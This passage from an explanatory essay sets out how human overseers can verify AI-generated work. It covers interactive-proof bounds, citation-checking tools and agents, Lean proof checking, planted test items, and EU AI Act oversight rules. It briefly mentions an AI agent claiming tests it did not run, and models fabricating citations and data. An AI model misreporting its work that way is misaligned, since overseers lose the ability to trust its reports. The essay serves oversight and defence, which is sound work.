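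This approach catches conclusions that depend on one false item, but it assumes the person's final judgment is correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that assumption. An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes when checking.

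Their running example is a conference schedule that, according to a model, has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She draws one requirement at random, prompts the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

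Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly. With J requirements, at least one of them broken, q is 1 − 1/J. Let c be the lowest probability that she does the check correctly, and a the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer (here a no longer stands for the model's overall accuracy). In the worst case, a check done wrongly always passes a false claim. If these values are the same in every round, then after n checks:

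P(accept a false claim) ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (ac)ⁿ

The limit on accepting false claims holds however the model adapts its answers, as long as the values of q and c are justified. It has the same form as the spot-check formula, with 1 − q in place of the base rate and c in place of the chance that a check works. The other formula accounts for the risk of mistaken rejection, which spot-check calculations leave out. Each further check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives the organiser another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake.

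Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements, the model always answers adequately, and the organiser does 98% of checks correctly. She needs 60 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. But the formula then guarantees only a 30% chance of accepting a good one. She could repeat a failed check before rejecting the schedule, which would save many good ones, but the formula does not account for this.

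Stronger checks avoid most of the problem. Freivalds' check is a shortcut for testing whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, and each random trial exposes a wrong result at least half the time. With the same 98% reliability, five trials give at most a 3.5% chance of accepting a wrong result and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one.

Zhang and colleagues use this task to show when several small checks are better than one complete check. In their example, a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so she might accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. Five Freivalds checks, which take the same total effort, lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept a right result at least 91% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assumed these reliability figures and did not test people. If the full multiplication were half as mentally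 demanding as they assumed, it would meet the same targets.

The method also needs a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model outputs. A lawyer can run such a check on the claim that all 19 cases in a brief exist by picking citations at random and looking them up in a database. But a lawyer can't check the soundness of the brief's argument this way, because nobody can list everything that would have to be true and look each item up.

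## Which checks catch what reading misses?

Software can look up every reference in a paper for a few cents, and a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical argument. Both expose fabrications that experts miss when reading. But each check compares a document with only one kind of outside source, so overseers need to know which falsehoods the check can't detect and how much time they will spend on its false alarms.

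### Looking up every reference

RefChecker, the program behind the audit of NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers, is free to run. Russinovich describes its three stages in *RefChecker*. The program first looks for each reference in five scholarly databases. It flags references that it can't find, that have a link or identifier that fails or leads to a different paper, or that list three or more authors, fewer than 60% of whom match. A language model then searches the web for the flagged references. It has to find a page for the work itself, because a mention in another paper's reference list may only repeat the mistake. If it finds one, the program compares the title, authors and year again.

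A similar rule would have exposed the invented *Twigg* decision, even though it appeared in a court order. In a scan of one conference, Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of the check at about $0.04 a paper. Each reference takes between one and ten seconds.

False alarms are a much bigger problem. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such programs on 104 references they had checked by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. A third of the test references were bad, far more than in an ordinary paper. If only 1% were bad and RefChecker's error rates stayed the same, about one in 50 of its flags would be correct.

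That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the test did not separate RefChecker's warnings of likely fabrication from its reports of minor errors. In an example from its documentation, RefChecker reports an error because a paper cited "Minh-Thang Luong" and the database had "Thang Luong". Similarly, most of the suspicious references in *Testing Our Foundations* were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary mistakes.

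A program can also misread the document. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, re-examined an earlier version of the same preprint, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The original program had copied stray text into identifiers and extracted no citations at all from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it had labeled phantoms was fabricated. Working from the papers' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). Nine attached a real work's subject to invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of them. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the original program had extracted nothing.

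The ACL conference on language processing deals with false alarms by having people confirm each flag. In 2026, according to ACL, software screened the final versions of accepted papers, and senior organisers then checked every flagged citation. They confirmed references to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers and rejected those papers. This division of labour is sensible, but it only establishes that a cited work exists. A program that compares titles and authors will pass a citation to a real paper even if that paper says the opposite of what the citing author claims.

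### Checking citations for courts

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI agents could check legal citations more thoroughly. They planted errors in excerpts from 245 appeal briefs filed before language models came into wide use, and added 300 model-written descriptions of cases. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of the agents caught.

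| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The quotation is not exact | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |

GPT-5 caught more errors, but about three in five of its flags were mistaken, compared with one in four of Claude Code's. Errors are rarer in real briefs, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong there.

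Much of the difficulty came from limited access to case law. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener look-up could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof of fabrication. Official page numbers are often available only in Westlaw and Lexis, which helps explain the poor results in the last row. A Canadian tribunal told a litigant that checking a case takes "a simple search on CanLII", a free national database, but the United States has no complete equivalent.

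The agents were also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps for an excerpt that typically contained two citations, and it reached the limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of excerpts. The longest brief that the Princeton team collected had more than 1,000 citations. Still, the agents found over ten slips that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest in a separate article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that courts could screen filings when they arrive, which would leave clerks more time to help people who represent themselves.

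Even with access to the cited text, models can miss wrong citations. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. The models detected 93% to 100% of the changes when Verma had swapped in an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they detected only 37% to 61% of the changes in court opinions, because they tended to accept any passage on the same topic. Some of these changes may not have been real errors, since legal analysts agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

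Models also differed in how readily they flagged citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 4% of valid citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% and wrongly flagged 13%. Both pairs of figures imply a d′ of about 1.4, so the two models were about equally good at distinguishing wrong citations from valid ones but used different thresholds for flagging them. Telling models to verify the claim on the cited page raised both detection and false alarms. Newer models may do better, but for now a person who needs to know whether a case supports an important point should read the cited page.

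### Attaching the source

A reader is more likely to look at a source if it is attached to the draft. After his chambers issued an order with AI-generated errors, Judge Henry Wingate wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that a second law clerk now reviews every draft, and that staff print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft (Wingate, 2025).

Requiring a Westlaw printout of every case cited in a draft should expose wholly invented cases before the judge sees them, because whoever prepares the draft won't find them to print. The printouts also make it easier to check quotations and holdings, although someone still has to read them. This check requires a subscription and takes a few minutes per case.

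Requiring clerks to attach printed precedents might not have caught the errors that prompted the requirement. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, Wingate's order referred to allegations, parties and declarations that did not exist. These were false statements about the lawsuit in front of him, so printed precedents would not have exposed them. Catching them would have required the clerk to also attach the complaint and the declarations that the order described.

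The copy also has to come from an independent source. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. The Court of Appeal in *Torres Campos* avoided this problem by asking for a copy of *Twigg* from an official reporter.

### Raw data and direct confirmation

Raw data serve the same purpose for a table of results, as Carlisle's work with spreadsheets showed. But examining them takes time and statistical skill. A careful fabricator, or a model asked to produce realistic measurements, could also avoid the copied blocks and odd digits he looked for.

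Repeating part of the work gives more independent evidence. If an AI agent reports that its program passed 200 tests, an overseer can run the tests on her own computer faster than she could read the agent's account of them. An experiment on patients is much harder to repeat, but a journal might ask the hospital whether it treated the patients, or compare a random sample of the study's spreadsheet with the original medical records.

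Asking a third party works if that party has direct knowledge and is free to answer honestly. Wirecard's auditor needed an answer from the bank, not the trustee. The reviewer should also find the bank's contact details herself, since a fabricator could supply false ones and fake the reply. Confirmation may take days or weeks, so it best suits a few facts on which a large decision depends.

### Checklists

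In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested COBPeer, an online checklist that tells reviewers what to look for, on 119 manuscripts of randomised trials. For eight of its nine items, the reviewer checks whether the authors fully reported something, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. For the ninth, the reviewer compares the trial's main outcome with the one the authors had registered in advance.

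The researchers recruited 119 students and junior clinicians who had never reviewed a trial, trained them online and gave each of them one manuscript. They asked participants to spend no more than 30 minutes on it but did not time them. Two experienced reviewers judged each manuscript separately to provide the correct answers.

The novices judged an average of 6.39 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' own reviewers. They caught 86% of the incompletely reported items and 61% of the switched outcomes, while the journals' reviewers caught 20% and 11%. Looking for switched outcomes is a source check, because the register is outside the manuscript. Most of the journals' reviewers had evidently either not looked at the register or not mentioned what they found.

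The comparison favours the checklist, because the novices had to answer all nine questions while the journals' reviewers wrote whatever they thought worth saying. A gap that a reviewer noticed but did not mention counted as missed. The novices also wrongly faulted 39% of the properly reported items, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers, so an editor who used the tool would need someone to check which of the novices' complaints were valid.

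Finding more faults may not lead to better papers either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers two trials in which reviewers' use of a checklist did not improve the final manuscripts. Adding a statistical reviewer improved them by 0.58 standard deviations, although that estimate also comes from only two small trials. A statistician can judge both whether the authors described an analysis and whether it is right.

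A checklist's wording greatly affects whether it catches fabrication. An invented trial can satisfy all eight reporting items. Questions such as "Does the registered outcome match?" or "Did you open the source for the main claim?" are more likely to expose an invention because they require the reviewer to look outside the document.

### Planted test items

Airport X-ray machines in many countries occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. These tests show how many weapons a screener misses and make weapons seem less rare.

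The signal detection formula gives an idea of how much the second effect could help. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible misses 90% of false items when 1% of items are false. If a manager plants enough false items to raise the share to 10%, the reviewer should miss 54%, but her false alarm rate would rise from about 0.05% to 1.8%. Planting can't help much when d′ is close to zero, because a reader who can't recognise an invented citation gains nothing from knowing there are more of them.

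Experiments partly support the method. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold when targets became rare again. More recently, Becker and colleagues found a narrower benefit, mainly for targets similar to the planted ones. Practising on fake references may therefore not make a reviewer better at spotting invented data.

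Planting flaws is a more dependable way to measure how often a check catches them. It showed how rarely Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, which counting ordinary approvals could not have revealed. The Princeton dataset tests software in the same way, and a court could use it to compare citation checkers before buying one. The results may still overstate a check's performance, because Wen and colleagues found that planted flaws can be much easier to detect than those that arise in training.

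Planted items also take up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove every one before the document is used, or the test could introduce the kind of error it was meant to catch.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the strictest source check. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very strongly only for short periods. OpenAI published the proof and a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. It obtained the proof on 18 October and the Lean version the next day (杨亮, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews).

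A Lean proof spells out every step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms and definitions, so fluent writing can't help a false argument pass. A reader must first check the file for unproved steps, which Lean lets authors mark with the word "sorry", and for added axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found neither in the main files of an earlier OpenAI release. Anyone can repeat the proof check with a second, independent kernel.

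The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one the author meant to prove. Fermat's last theorem, for example, is that for every whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If someone translating this into Lean wrote "some" instead of "every", Lean would accept a proof for n = 3, which mathematicians have had since the eighteenth century. The proof would be correct but would establish a much weaker theorem. For local smoothing, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement defines waves, measures their focusing and covers the dimensions as Sogge intended. She doesn't have to check the proof, which is usually far longer than the statement.

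Lean's public leaderboard uses the same division. Software verifies submitted solutions, but new problem statements go through careful review before being added.

Formal proofs have become much easier to produce. OpenAI took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. But models can produce results faster than people can check their formal statements. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Four days later, 42% had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the released proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal in research mathematics.

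A formal proof can also show that a reader's suspicion is unfounded. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that the written version of one OpenAI proof dwelt on routine steps and buried its main idea, which would normally make him suspicious. He acknowledged the Lean proof but said it gave him no understanding. That hardly matters to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the idea elsewhere still needs a readable explanation.

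### Which check suits which fabrication?

The table lists the most direct check for each kind of falsehood and what could still get past it.

| Fabrication | Check that exposes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented paper or court case | Looking it up in a complete database | Inventions that have entered the database |
| Real title with invented authors or a wrong identifier | Comparing every detail with a single record | Changes that look like misprints |
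| Invented quotation | Searching the original text | Real quotations taken out of context |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Reading the cited page | Contrary sources that the author left out |
| Invented measurements | Examining raw data or repeating part of the work | Carefully made false data |
| False bank balance | Asking the bank directly | Collusion by someone at the bank |
| Test that an AI agent did not run | Running the test again | Faults that the test does not cover |
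| Mathematical proof with a false step | A proof-checking program | A formal statement that means something else |

Checklists and planted items are not among these checks because neither exposes a particular kind of fabrication. A checklist makes a reviewer more likely to do one of these checks, and planted items measure how often she succeeds.

### Ten hours for 100 reports

Suppose an overseer has ten hours to check 100 research reports written by an AI model, each with 40 references. She could skim each report for six minutes, but she would catch few plausible fabrications. She can do better by dividing her time.

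| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Run software on all 4,000 references and check its flags by hand | 4 hours |
| Examine ten randomly chosen reports in depth | 5 hours |
| Examine two more reports that contain planted faults | 1 hour |

If 1% of the references are invented, there are 40 to find. Software that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones produces 38 correct flags and 198 false alarms. Running it costs about $4 at RefChecker's reported price, and checking all 236 flags at a minute each takes her just under four hours. But if the software flagged half of the real references, as RefChecker did in the independent test, checking the flags would take about 34 hours. She should measure its false alarm rate on a few reports first, and check only the most serious warnings if there are too many.

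For each in-depth check, she spends half an hour on the claim that matters most to the report's conclusion. She opens its source, reads the relevant page and reruns the analysis if she can. Suppose 20 of the 100 reports have a serious fault that a reference check would not reveal, and her in-depth check of a faulty report finds the fault 70% of the time. Her ten checks then have a 79% chance of finding at least one such fault. If only one report is faulty, the chance is 7%. Any report that could lead to an irreversible decision should therefore get a full check, whether or not she draws it at random.

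The planted faults let her check her assumption that she catches 70% of faults. A colleague puts one fault into each of two other reports and mixes them with the ten, so she doesn't know which they are. If she spent that hour on two more random reports instead, her chance of finding a real fault would rise from 79% to 85%. She can learn very little from two planted faults, but after ten such batches she will have examined 20. If she has caught 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which is wide but much better than a guess.

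The best division depends on what she finds. If the first in-depth checks reveal the same fault in three reports, she should stop sampling and look for that fault in all 100, preferably with software. If several batches have almost no invented references, she can check only a random sample of the software's flags and use the time saved to check more reports in depth. An AI critic could help her choose what to examine, but she should keep some checks random in case it misses the same faults as the author.

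### Is it enough to name a human overseer?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

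These conditions are useful but probably not enough. Errors in ChatGPT's advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command they could have refused. An overseer who knows about automation bias and has full authority to intervene may still lack the time or the independent source needed to find a particular error.

The article sets stricter requirements for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Two checks are better than one, but both people may make the same mistake if they look at the same two photographs. Checking the person's identity documents would provide more independent evidence.

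There are good reasons not to require a detection rate by law. A rate that suits medical scans would make little sense for job applications, and companies could meet a fixed target by planting easy faults. Naming a responsible person also helps, because a fault is only caught if someone can act on the warning. But Article 14 requires effective oversight, so regulators could reasonably ask companies how many realistic planted faults their overseers catch, how long the overseers have for each decision, and what they can consult besides the system's own output.

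Companies have more time to collect this evidence because an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
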